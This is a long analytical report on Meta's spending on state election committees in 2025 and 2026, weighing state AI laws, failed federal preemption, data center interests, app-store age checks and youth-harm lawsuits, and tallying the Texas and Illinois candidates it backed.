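The state laws of 2025 offer some evidence of how much trouble a patchwork causes. California, Maine, New York and Utah passed rules on telling people they are talking to a machine. Maine's covers chatbots in commerce that might mislead a reasonable consumer, Utah's covers mental health chatbots, and New York's covers AI companions. A company could satisfy most of these requirements by giving every user in the country a clear notice. It might need to adjust the wording and timing, but it would not have to train a different model.

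Other state laws conflict more seriously. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and follow rules on data and advertising. It also gives suppliers a legal defence if they adopt certain policies. Illinois and Nevada forbid AI itself from providing therapy. A start-up selling an AI therapist could therefore operate in Utah but not in the other two states, and would have a stronger complaint than Meta about a patchwork of state laws.

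Companies can often deal with differences between state laws by following the strictest state's rules everywhere. This reduces the cost of compliance, but it gives California's legislators influence over products used in states where nobody elected them. That influence is a reasonable objection to state regulation, and a better one than the number of bills. It also helps explain why a company might care so much about elections in one large state.

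Defenders of state rules reply that states are acting because Congress has not. The Texas Tribune summarises their view that state legislators can set up safeguards quickly and suit them to local needs, while a gridlocked Congress may never agree on a national standard. PYMNTS reported that Chelsea Canada of the National Conference of State Legislatures also called inaction in Congress a key driver of the state laws. She compared AI with data privacy, where many states passed their own laws when there was no federal standard. Companies in the United States already deal with state differences in tax, insurance and consumer protection, as is normal in a federal system.

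The technology industry is partly responsible for the lack of federal rules that states are trying to address. Axios observed that the industry's lobbyists had been very effective at fighting off unwanted regulation in Washington, helped by Congress's general difficulty in passing anything. Meta, which also spends heavily on lobbying, may sincerely want a single national standard, but presumably a light one. If it dislikes the national rules on offer, it might prefer to have none.

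State legislators were also becoming more cautious without an election campaign from Meta. Gluck and colleagues found that in 2025 legislators moved away from broad frameworks towards narrower laws that often required little more than disclosure. No state passed a law that year as broad as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and Virginia's governor vetoed the bill that came closest.

### The attempts to override state laws

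Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. For the industry, this would be the most complete solution to the patchwork, and its failure in 2025 made state legislatures more important. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version of it, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Meta announced its California committee about eight weeks later. That September, Alla Valente, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CIO Dive that federal regulation was clearly not coming and that influence over AI policy now lay in the statehouses.

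The sequence makes Meta's explanation more believable, though it can't prove that the Senate vote caused the spending. Republican lawmakers tried again that November to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but failed again.

President Trump then tried to limit the state laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The order could not repeal state laws, but it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws imposing undue burdens. By then, Meta's committees had spent money on the primaries in Texas and Illinois.

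Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that on 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, existing federal rules would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had said the president had no such authority either.

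Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had decided the lawsuits against it, which came from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The governor signed the new version, which is based mainly on giving people notice, on 14 May 2026. EPIC said it dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had been trying to scale the law back since 2025 and had already delayed it once.

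Preemption proposals in Congress gradually became narrower. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the original cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes national requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits and reports of safety incidents. The bill would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills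 Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, and predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms but that a federal standard is possible. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in force. This would leave Meta with much of the patchwork it complained about. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that the president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto any bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate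 still offered competing views at a panel.

Even the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have left Meta with good reasons to care about state politics. It might have displaced parts of California's SB 53, but it preserved state protections for minors, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and laws that apply to businesses generally. California's companion chatbot law and many of the rules that affect Meta as the owner of social networks seem likely to survive under those exceptions. The social network rules matter less to a company that only develops models.

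### Data centers

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, depend on land, electricity, water and tax arrangements, which state and local governments largely control. A national standard for AI models would not settle whether a Texas county can refuse a data center. The three aims Meta announced for its umbrella committee do not mention data centers, but the priorities listed on Meta's political engagement page include policies that make it possible to build and maintain its physical infrastructure.

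Meta has three data center projects in Texas: Fort Worth, Temple and El Paso. The Texas Tribune describes conflict between state and local officials over whether to regulate such developments. The state is short of water, and data centers can need large amounts of it for cooling. They also use so much electricity that residents worry about strain on the grid and about paying for new power lines through their bills.

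Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, considered a moratorium on new data centers in February 2026. The county's commissioners voted it down after a state senator warned that Texas counties had no authority to impose one. None of Meta's three sites is in Hood County, but the state legislature matters to anyone building in Texas because it could give counties the power to stop projects or confirm that they don't have it. The leaders of both chambers have listed data centers among their priorities for the 2027 session, and the winners of the 2026 elections will vote on any proposals.

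Meta also has a long-term financial interest in Illinois energy policy, which has little to do with how the state regulates chatbots. In June 2025 it signed a 20-year agreement with Constellation covering about 1.1 gigawatts of output from Constellation's Clinton nuclear plant, starting in 2027. The plant will continue to supply the local grid, and the agreement helps keep it open after a state subsidy ends.

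Meta reported $454.52 billion of commitments that it cannot cancel, most of them for AI infrastructure, in its filing for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 7,000 times the $65 million it put into election spending. The figure is not limited to Texas and Illinois, and it dates from a year after Meta funded the committees, so it isn't evidence of what Meta was thinking in 2025. But with commitments this large, even a relatively small gain would make the election spending worthwhile. If a state rule delayed a project, Meta would still owe money under contracts like these.

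The figure also weakens the claim that state laws were threatening investment in AI, because Meta made huge commitments while the patchwork of state laws was growing. It might have committed even more under lighter rules, or invested more of the money in particular states, but there is no sign that state laws caused a general drop in investment.

Data centers may explain Meta's early interest in Texas better than AI laws do, since Texas had already cut back its main AI bill before Meta set up the committees. A simpler explanation is that Texas and Illinois hold their primaries in March, earlier than most states, so a committee that wanted to influence the 2026 elections had reason to start there. Meta has not said what its priorities in Texas were, so it is hard to tell how much each consideration mattered.

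### Parents and app stores

One of the umbrella committee's aims was to put parents in charge of their children's use of apps and AI. To that end, Meta wants a law requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child can download an app. Apple and Google would have to do most of this work, because they run the two main app stores for phones.

Meta again argues that a patchwork of laws on young people's internet use burdens parents and protects teenagers inconsistently, while an app store would let parents approve downloads in one place. The proposal has practical advantages. A family might have to prove a child's age only once instead of to every app, and fewer companies would need to handle identity documents. Parents would also hear about an app before their child started using it.

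The main weakness is that approving a download does little about what happens afterwards. A parent who allows Instagram doesn't choose which posts it recommends or what its chatbots say to a 14-year-old. Children can also reach many services through a web browser, without an app store. Adults may have to give up some privacy to prove that they aren't children. An app-store law could supplement rules for the apps themselves, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

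Meta has a commercial interest in how legislators divide these duties. It was facing lawsuits over harm to young users when it launched the committees, and a law centred on app stores would move some of the responsibility for keeping children off unsuitable apps to Apple and Google. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it shows that Meta wanted some state regulation, aimed at a different part of the industry.

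Meta might still face new duties under such a system. If an app store told Instagram that a user was 13, Meta would find it much harder to claim it didn't know. That would make it easier to enforce age-based rules against Meta, such as the break reminders in California's chatbot law.

Utah and Texas passed app-store age laws in 2025, and a federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect. Meta had welcomed Utah's law, even though state-by-state app-store rules could create the same kind of patchwork for Apple and Google that Meta complained about for AI.

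## What legal challenges did Meta face, and do they explain the spending?

In February 2026, Meta was on trial in two states over harm to children while its new committees were buying their first political advertisements. Zuckerberg was at the Los Angeles court on 18 February, the same day news outlets reported Meta's plan to spend $65 million on state elections. Readers could reasonably have suspected that Meta wanted politicians' help with its lawsuits.

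The dates alone are weak evidence that the lawsuits explain the spending. Meta had moved the money about five months before 18 February, which was mostly when more people heard about it. But the lawsuits were older than the committees, and Meta had good reason to take them seriously well before any jury reached a verdict.

### The cases in February 2026

The Los Angeles trial began on 27 January. It was the first "bellwether" in a large group of personal injury claims, a test case that helps both sides estimate what the other claims are worth. Such suits started in January 2022, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the legal note in its first-quarter report. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook and Instagram cause "social media addiction" and damage users' mental health, mostly among people under 18. School districts, municipalities and tribal nations have brought similar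 claims, and lawyers for more than 100,000 people have demanded arbitration.

The second trial began on 2 February in a New Mexico state court. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023. He alleged that Meta called its platforms safe for children despite warnings from its employees, that its recommendation systems steered children's accounts towards sexual material and predatory adults, and that weak age checks let adults contact children.

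Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. New Mexico therefore sued Meta over how it designed its products and what it told the public about them, according to *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a New Mexico Department of Justice briefing for legislators.

Many more state cases were pending. A group of 29 states had sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and eight others had sued in their own courts. Some states had since added claims about age verification and AI chatbots to their suits, so Meta's legal trouble over children was partly connected to the AI laws it complained about.

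Meta was also defending a federal antitrust case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020 to break up the company, alleging that it had violated competition law, partly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The trial ended in May 2025, and Meta was still waiting for the decision when it funded its committees. The court ruled for Meta on 18 November, and the FTC filed notice of appeal on 20 January 2026.

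The FTC appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, where the US Chamber of Commerce sided with Meta, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. In October, the FTC was still asking the court to revive the case, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported. Losing Instagram and WhatsApp would probably have hurt Meta more than any fine. But the case is a poor explanation for Meta's spending on state elections, because state legislators have no say in a federal agency's lawsuit.

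### The first verdicts

On 24 March the New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, a total of $375 million.

A day later, the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million in compensatory and punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. Meta said it would appeal.

Meta's share of the verdict, $4.2 million, is trivial for a company that made about $60 billion in profit in 2025. The verdict mattered because many similar claims were waiting. If each of the 100,000 people demanding arbitration won the same amount, Meta would owe $420 billion. It won't owe that much, because many of the claims are probably weaker and arbitrators decide each one separately.

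In the second phase of the New Mexico case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided without a jury whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal claim that lets a court order someone to stop and repair a harm to the community. The state asked for about $3.7 billion. On 6 August the judge ruled that the platforms were a nuisance but awarded only about $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people. The awards from the two phases totaled $942 million.

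The judge also ordered changes to the apps in New Mexico. For Torrez, the most important were better handling of reports of child sexual abuse, limits on how chatbots interact with children, and a cap on young people's time on Meta's platforms, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). On 8 September Meta asked the court to vacate both judgments, and the court stayed the judgment, according to Rijo, citing Meta's third-quarter filing.

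### The settlement with 52 attorneys general

The 29 states' case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August, starting with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children, misled families about the dangers and illegally collected data from children under 13. Meta had warned in pretrial filings that the states' damages calculation could in theory produce penalties of $1.4 trillion, close to the company's market value. The states' lawyers had suggested that about $200 billion was a more realistic target, according to Fortune (2026).

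Meta settled eight days into the trial and denied wrongdoing. The agreement covers 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. New Mexico and Florida were the only states that did not join. Florida's attorney general thought the terms too lenient, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani in *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

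Meta could pay up to about $18.59 billion, but part of that depends on what its competitors do. Rijo's breakdown of the filing has four parts:

- About $12.7 billion goes to the participating states in annual instalments over ten years.
- About $5.3 billion is conditional.
- About $500 million settles separate privacy claims by 49 states and territories.
- $75 million covers the states' investigation and legal costs.

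Meta owes the conditional money only if YouTube and TikTok make matching payments and adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks for teenagers. Half depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If neither company pays, Meta would owe roughly $13.3 billion. News reports and official statements give different totals, from $17 billion up, partly because some leave out the smaller items.

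The agreement also requires Meta to set default limits for users under 18 of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions, and direct messages are exempt. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. The federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states on the day Meta announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

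### The $25 billion privacy penalty

New Mexico's older lawsuit against Meta, filed in 2021, concerns the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz harvested data from about 87 million Facebook profiles for a political consulting firm. The firm used the data for targeted advertising, and its clients included Trump's 2016 campaign. The case later expanded to cover Facebook's statements about hate speech and misinformation. Most other states gave up their Cambridge Analytica claims in the August settlement, but New Mexico went to trial alone, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

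On 25 September the jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. For each statement, it counted one violation for every person in New Mexico who might have seen it, according to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026). For some statements the jury counted all 2.1 million residents, although only 1.4 million used Facebook. The total was 43,899,720 violations, according to *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026).

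At $5,000 per violation, the penalty would have exceeded $219 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

The penalty is about 50 times what Meta agreed to pay 49 other states and territories for their privacy claims, and it may well shrink. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the penalty's weakest point was counting violations without proof that any particular person saw or relied on a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University suspected the jury had counted the same people many times. If Meta loses in the state courts, it could still ask the US Supreme Court to find the penalty unconstitutionally excessive. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law cautioned that size alone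 would not get the penalty overturned, because New Mexico's law allows a penalty for every wilful violation.

Meta has said it will appeal. It has set money aside for the case without disclosing the amount, and it may have to post a bond during the appeal. Interest accrues at 15%, or about $3.75 billion, a year. One week's interest would be about $72 million, more than Meta put into its two large committees.

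### Why litigation might have mattered

The cases dwarf the election spending, with the exception of the Los Angeles verdict:

| Case | Who decided | Date in 2026 | Amount for Meta | Multiple of $65 million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, youth safety | Jury | 24 March | $375 million | 5.8 | Meta |
| Los Angeles, personal injury | Jury | 25 March | $4.2 million | 0.06 | Meta |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | Judge | 6 August | about $567 million | 8.7 | Associated Press |
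| 52 attorneys general | Settlement | 26 August | up to about $18.59 billion | 286 | Rijo |
| New Mexico, privacy | Jury, then judge | 21 October | $25 billion | 385 | ABC News |

If election spending had even a small chance of preventing another case like the last two, it would be a good investment. This is a reason to take the litigation theory seriously, but it doesn't prove it, because the same reasoning applies to Meta's even larger data center contracts.

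A better argument for linking the lawsuits to the spending is that state legislators write many of the laws that plaintiffs use. The two New Mexico cases show how much the penalty can depend on how juries count violations. Both cases used the same consumer protection law, with a maximum of $5,000 per violation, but one jury counted 75,000 violations and the other nearly 44 million. Legislators could limit future penalties by defining a violation more narrowly or capping the total. They could also make the law harsher. Torrez wants to modernise it, and the Associated Press noted that the $375 million penalty would have been $3 billion if the old law's amounts had kept up with inflation.

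Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to improve its age checks but did not require the strictest kind, leaving that choice to the state legislature. The New Mexico Department of Justice then recommended a social media safety bill that would make age verification mandatory, along with an overhaul of consumer protection law. Torrez expected resistance, and said that "Meta's army of lawyers and lobbyists" would be at work in Santa Fe, the state capital, and in Washington.

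The umbrella committee's stated aim of putting parents in charge fits this explanation well. When Meta (2026) announced the August settlement, it also repeated its call for laws that would make app stores verify ages. The settlement ended most of the states' lawsuits, but it gave Meta another reason to care what state legislatures did about children. Meta now has to find users under 18 who give a false birthday, and verified ages from Apple and Google would make that much easier.

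### The problem with the dates

The verdicts can't have caused Meta's spending, because the company funded its committees months earlier. This timing is a common objection to the litigation theory, but companies can also act on the risk of losing. In October, Meta (2025) told investors that the youth trials scheduled for 2026 "may ultimately result in a material loss." The warning came a month after Meta launched its umbrella committee, but the company's lawyers had presumably seen the risk earlier.

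A federal jury had already found Meta liable on 1 August 2025 under California's privacy law, in a suit over data from Flo, a period-tracking app. The plaintiffs want $5,000 for each member of a group that they say could include about 1.6 million people, or $8 billion in total. California's legislature could change the privacy law for future cases. The verdict came within weeks of Meta's payment to its California committee, but Meta may have paid in July, before the jury decided, and nobody has shown that one led to the other.

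The theory that lawsuits drove the spending fits the longer history less well. Families began suing Meta in January 2022, and the large state cases followed in 2023. Meta spent more on lobbying during those years but did not set up committees for state elections. If lawsuits over children were enough reason to set up the committees, Meta already had that reason two years earlier.

In mid-2025, the youth trials were getting closer, which gives the litigation theory some support. The Senate also rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, which better explains why Meta turned to state elections in particular. Meta took the refunds in July and August 2026, close to the settlement, but here too it is hard to infer a motive from the dates.

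### What election spending could not fix

Winning state legislative races would have done little to help Meta in the cases it was already fighting, because juries and judges decided those under the laws in force when the events took place. New Mexico's constitution bars the legislature from passing an act that affects either side's rights in a pending case, so even a legislature sympathetic to Meta would have struggled to cancel the $25 billion penalty.

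Some of the most important rules are also federal. Only Congress can amend Section 230 or the children's privacy law that the 29 states relied on, but Meta set up its committees for state and local races. Federal lobbying, on which Meta was already spending heavily, would be a more sensible way to change those laws.

Legislators have some control over the money once a state has won it. In New Mexico they will decide how to distribute the public nuisance award, and in California the legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the money, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). This gives Meta little reason to spend on elections, because it pays the same amount whichever programme receives the money.

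Meta said it was spending because of AI laws. Its own explanation is not very strong evidence, particularly since any company would rather talk about competition with China than about a trial over children's mental health. But other people in the AI industry behaved similarly. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, although the suits against Facebook and Instagram gave him no obvious reason to do so. AI regulation was evidently enough to persuade some donors to spend very large sums.

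The most likely explanation is that AI laws and the failure of preemption prompted Meta to create the committees, while the lawsuits gave it another reason to care who sat in state legislatures. The two motives overlapped, since a legislator who votes on companion chatbots is voting on both AI and child safety. Judge Biedscheid's order on chatbots also covered some of the same ground as California's SB 243. Public filings show only payments, but internal documents might show how Meta weighed the two motives.

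### Attorneys general

The races Meta spent money on are better evidence of its motive than the timing of the spending. State attorneys general decide whether to sue, which claims to bring and when to settle, and voters elect them in 43 states, including New Mexico and California. Large sums spent on friendly candidates for attorney general, or against the officials suing Meta, would be much stronger evidence that the lawsuits motivated the spending than money for state legislators, who vote on many subjects.

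Meta's party committees have a stated purpose broad enough to include these races, but their best-documented early spending was on campaigns for other offices, such as Kelly Hancock's for Texas comptroller.

Meta would have had a limited chance of stopping the lawsuits through these elections. Attorneys general of both parties sued the company and joined the settlement, so helping one party defeat the other would not have removed the threat. Some attorneys general are also appointed rather than elected. New Jersey, where the governor appoints the attorney general, was one of the first four states in the Oakland trial. Tennessee, where the state supreme court makes the appointment, was trying its own case against Meta that summer.

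A full check would have to cover Meta's direct gifts to state candidates and national party groups, as well as the four committees. Meta's money could reach a race for attorney general through a party group without Meta's name appearing next to the candidate's. Because the group pools gifts from many donors, it would also be hard to say how much of the money was Meta's.

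## Whom did Meta back in Texas, Illinois and other states, and who won?

Public filings and news reports identify 16 candidates outside California whom Meta's committees supported: 12 Republicans in Texas and four Democrats in Illinois. None was running for attorney general, although Texas had an open race for that office in the same primary. This counts against the theory that Meta was trying to replace the officials who were suing it.

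One of the four Illinois candidates won. This section gives results only for the Illinois primaries; for Texas, it lists whom Meta supported and how much it spent.

### Texas

Forge the Future Project launched its first advertisements on 20 February 2026, 11 days before the Republican primary on 3 March. Early voting had already begun. By primary day the committee had spent a little over $1.2 million, which Waltens broke down by candidate from its filings:

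| Candidate | Office sought | Spending in support |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly Hancock | Comptroller | about $495,000 |
| Trent Ashby | State Senate | about $194,000 |
| David Cook | State Senate | about $174,000 |
| Brett Ligon | State Senate | about $152,000 |
| Cole Hefner | State House (incumbent) | nearly $38,000 |
| Cody Harris | State House (incumbent) | nearly $38,000 |
| Morgan Meyer | State House (incumbent) | about $29,000 |
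| Helen Kerwin | State House (incumbent) | $27,000 to $30,000 |
| Pat Curry | State House (incumbent) | $27,000 to $30,000 |
| Caroline Harris Davila | State House (incumbent) | about $23,000 |
| Lacey Hull | State House (incumbent) | about $21,000 |
| Janie Lopez | State House (incumbent) | just under $9,000 |

Hancock is a slightly odd choice for the largest sum, because the comptroller doesn't vote on AI bills. Part of the reason is that he was running statewide, which is expensive. But the office also matters to anyone building data centers in Texas, because the comptroller decides which ones qualify for an exemption from the state's 6.25% sales tax on their equipment. On $1 billion of equipment, that tax would be $62.5 million, nearly as much as Meta put into its two large committees. The legislature sets the terms of the exemption, so a friendly comptroller could not grant it at will,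 and Meta has not given this as a reason for supporting Hancock. He was also already acting comptroller, which made him close to an incumbent, and Meta said it preferred incumbents.

The three Senate candidates received about $520,000 in total, an average of about $173,000 each. The eight House members received an average of about $27,000. A Senate seat is worth more to a company that wants votes on a bill because the Texas Senate has 31 members and the House has 150. Senators also normally serve four-year terms, compared with two years for House members.

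The committee spent much more per voter on the Senate races than on Hancock's. Recent Republican primaries in Texas have drawn roughly two million voters, so the committee spent about 25 cents per likely voter in the comptroller's race. An average Senate district would have about 65,000 of those voters, which puts the spending there at well over $2 each. Districts that elect Republicans have more Republican primary voters than average, so the true figure is lower, but it is still several times what the committee spent per voter on Hancock.

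None of the three Senate candidates was a sitting senator. Ashby, a state House member from Lufkin, was running for an open Senate seat in East Texas, and Ligon was also running for an open seat. A new senator could hold a seat for many years, and an outside group's money probably matters more when voters don't yet know the candidates well. The sums for House members look more like a gesture of support, particularly the $9,000 for Lopez, which would pay for little more than a mailing or two.

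Meta's committee doesn't seem to have spent much on the Texas runoffs of 26 May 2026, which were held between the top two candidates in primaries where nobody won more than half the vote. On 22 June, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, the anonymous tracker, still put Meta's total for Texas and Illinois at $1.9 million, slightly less than the two party committees had told the tax authority they spent by the end of March. According to the tracker, some state spending appears only in bulk filings, so its total may be incomplete.

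### Illinois

Meta gave Making Our Tomorrow $750,000 on 12 February, a day after the committee's founding date in state records. Between 18 February and 9 March, the committee made 39 payments totaling $561,032, all to one firm, Progressive Campaign Solutions, according to Illinois filings compiled by Follow the Money IL. The same records list Brian Rice, the Meta vice-president who heads META California, as the committee's chair. Much like the Texas filings, they name Meta as the direct donor and do not mention the umbrella committee.

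The committee supported four candidates for the state legislature in the Democratic primary on 17 March. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* called the result a "dismal showing". Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat. Incumbent state representative Jaime Andrade lost, as did Aja Kearney and Adam Braun.

Miguel Alvelo Rivera won the nomination in Andrade's district, the 40th. United Working Families, a left-wing Chicago political organisation with close ties to labor unions, congratulated him in its *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) and attacked the money that billionaires from inside and outside Illinois had spent on the primary.

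IPM Newsroom put the cost of the four races at about $750,000, which matches what Meta had given the committee by then. The public totals do not show how the committee divided the money among the candidates. An even split of the $694,332 that ProPublica records for the quarter would be about $174,000 each, roughly the average for a Senate candidate in Texas.

The Illinois primary has no runoff, so the candidate with the most votes becomes the nominee. Democrats dominate Chicago's seats in the legislature, so Kendrick's primary was very likely harder than the general election in November. The other three did not win the Democratic nomination.

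A committee funded by the sports betting companies DraftKings and FanDuel offers a comparison for judging whether Meta chose badly or its advertising failed. The committee spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races in the Chicago area, and its candidates won seven of them, according to IPM Newsroom. The three who lost were Andrade, Kearney and Braun, who also had Meta's support. Four of the seven winners were incumbents whom Meta's committee had not supported.

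The betting companies and Meta therefore did equally badly in the three races they shared. Most of the difference between the betting companies' seven wins out of ten and Meta's one out of four comes from the other races each picked. If Meta had also put a little money behind those four incumbents, its record would have been five wins out of eight, and the legislature would probably have the same members.

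The three losing candidates backed by both Meta and the betting companies had more outside help than Meta's spending alone suggests. Support from large companies may have hurt them with Democratic primary voters, especially if their opponents made an issue of it. But the betting companies' seven winners don't seem to have suffered much from the same kind of support. Meta and the betting companies may instead have backed candidates who most needed the money because they were already in trouble.

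Meta was also a minor spender in Illinois. Outside groups spent more than $50 million on the state's primaries, most of it on races for Congress, and Meta's share was less than 2%. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent much more than Meta, about $10 million, opposing Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for the US Senate, but she won comfortably.

### Other states

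Meta's committees backed primary candidates from both parties, particularly in states considering data center moratoriums or AI bills, according to a New York Times report cited by Anastasakos. This suggests the campaign extended beyond Texas and Illinois, but the only other state she names is California.

At the end of March, Forge the Future Project had about $1.4 million left and Making Our Tomorrow about $2.1 million, so both could still afford several more campaigns of the size they had just run. After its refunds to Meta, the American Technology Excellence Project had at most $23 million for states other than California. If Meta funded the two party committees separately, the limit rises to $28.5 million. Actual spending may have been far below these limits.

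The Tech Oversight Project estimates that more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state races by August. Meta's spending in Texas and Illinois accounts for only about $2 million of that, and much of the rest went to California. It is uncertain how much Meta spent in the remaining states, whose filings the anonymous tracker does not cover.

### What the advertisements said

Meta's best-documented advertisement outside California, for Hancock, did not mention AI or data centers. It promoted low taxes and his efforts to improve education, according to the Houston Chronicle story excerpted by The Weaker Party. Meta chose candidates it considered friendly to AI and then advertised them on other issues.

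Other AI donors also campaigned mostly on issues unrelated to AI in races for Congress. One advertisement from Leading the Future's Republican committee called the Texas candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". It came closest to the subject of AI when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune reported. Political Bytes (2026), a news summary site, found that AI-funded groups were advertising on immigration and health care. These included groups that want stricter AI rules, so companies trying to avoid regulation are not the only ones campaigning on other issues.

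Critics can fairly say that such advertising hides what the sponsor wants. A Texan who sees an advertisement about taxes doesn't learn why a company from California paid for it. Given how most voters feel about AI and data centers, explaining Meta's interest honestly might have lost the candidate votes, in which case Meta would be benefiting from voters' ignorance. If the candidate wins, Meta gains an ally on a subject the campaign never raised, and voters may not learn where their senator stands until a data center bill comes up.

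The committees' generic names make this worse. According to The Texas Tribune, AI donors obscure their connection to the industry partly by using such names. Making Our Tomorrow told Illinois that its purpose was to support candidates and communities, which could describe almost any political group.

The usual reply is that the sponsors left AI out because it would not have won votes, whether or not it would have lost any. A hospital company or labor union that wants a candidate to win will also talk about taxes or crime if polls show that those subjects move voters. An advertisement about AI might have wasted money in early 2026, because few people were choosing a comptroller on that basis. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told reporters that the debate over AI was still in its infancy and would develop over future elections, according to Political Bytes.

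Others can still raise a subject that a sponsor leaves out. Opponents can tell voters that Meta is paying for the advertisements, and journalists in Texas did so within days. The Texas Tribune found that many of the congressional candidates whom AI groups supported set out their views on AI on their own websites. Texas law requires a political advertisement to name whoever paid for it, and the committee's registered name there includes Meta's, so an attentive viewer had a fair chance of learning that Meta was involved. In Illinois, the committee's name did not include Meta's.

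Both sides have a point, but the reply is a better explanation of why Meta's advertisements were about taxes than an answer to the complaint. Although a campaign can reasonably choose its best subject, Meta chose the candidates for one reason and gave voters another. This matters less for Hancock, since taxes are a large part of a comptroller's job and AI regulation is not. It matters more for legislative candidates like Ashby and Cook, because the winners of those races will vote on data centers in the 2027 session.

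Meta states that its four committees support state candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities", and that giving to a candidate does not mean it agrees with all of the candidate's positions. The company may therefore have no opinion on the schools policy promoted in the ads it funded.

### Counting wins and losses

Meta's committees backed candidates in at least 16 races outside California. Nine of those candidates were legislators running for re-election, eight in Texas and one in Illinois. In Illinois, one of the committees' four candidates won, and the incumbent was among the three who lost.

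Most of the 16 were running in primaries where the winner could expect an easy general election, because the committees mainly supported Republicans in Republican areas of Texas and Democrats around Chicago. But Lopez's district in the Rio Grande Valley and Meyer's in Dallas have both had close general elections within the past decade. Incumbents can also lose Texas primaries, as more than a dozen Republican members of the state House did in 2024.

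A raw win rate would count every race equally, but Meta spent much more on some than on others. The eight Texas House members made up half of the 16 candidates but received about 11% of the money. If all eight won and every other Texas candidate lost, Meta could truthfully announce nine wins in 16 races despite having lost every Texas race on which it spent more than $40,000.

A more basic problem is that a win rate measures how often Meta's candidates won, not how often they won because of Meta. Suppose $27,000 of advertising raises an incumbent's chance of winning from 95% to 96%. A committee that supports eight such incumbents will usually win seven or eight races, but its spending adds only 0.08 of a seat on average. If the same committee instead spends much more on four close races and raises each candidate's chance from 45% to 50%, it will lose about half of them but add 0.2 of a seat.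 These numbers are invented, but they show how a committee could raise its win rate by spending money where it gains fewer seats.

Robert Peters, a state senator running for Congress in Illinois, lost the same night after Fairshake spent about $817,000 against him. Fairshake could count the race as a success, but Peters finished so far behind that IPM Newsroom questioned how much the spending had affected the outcome.

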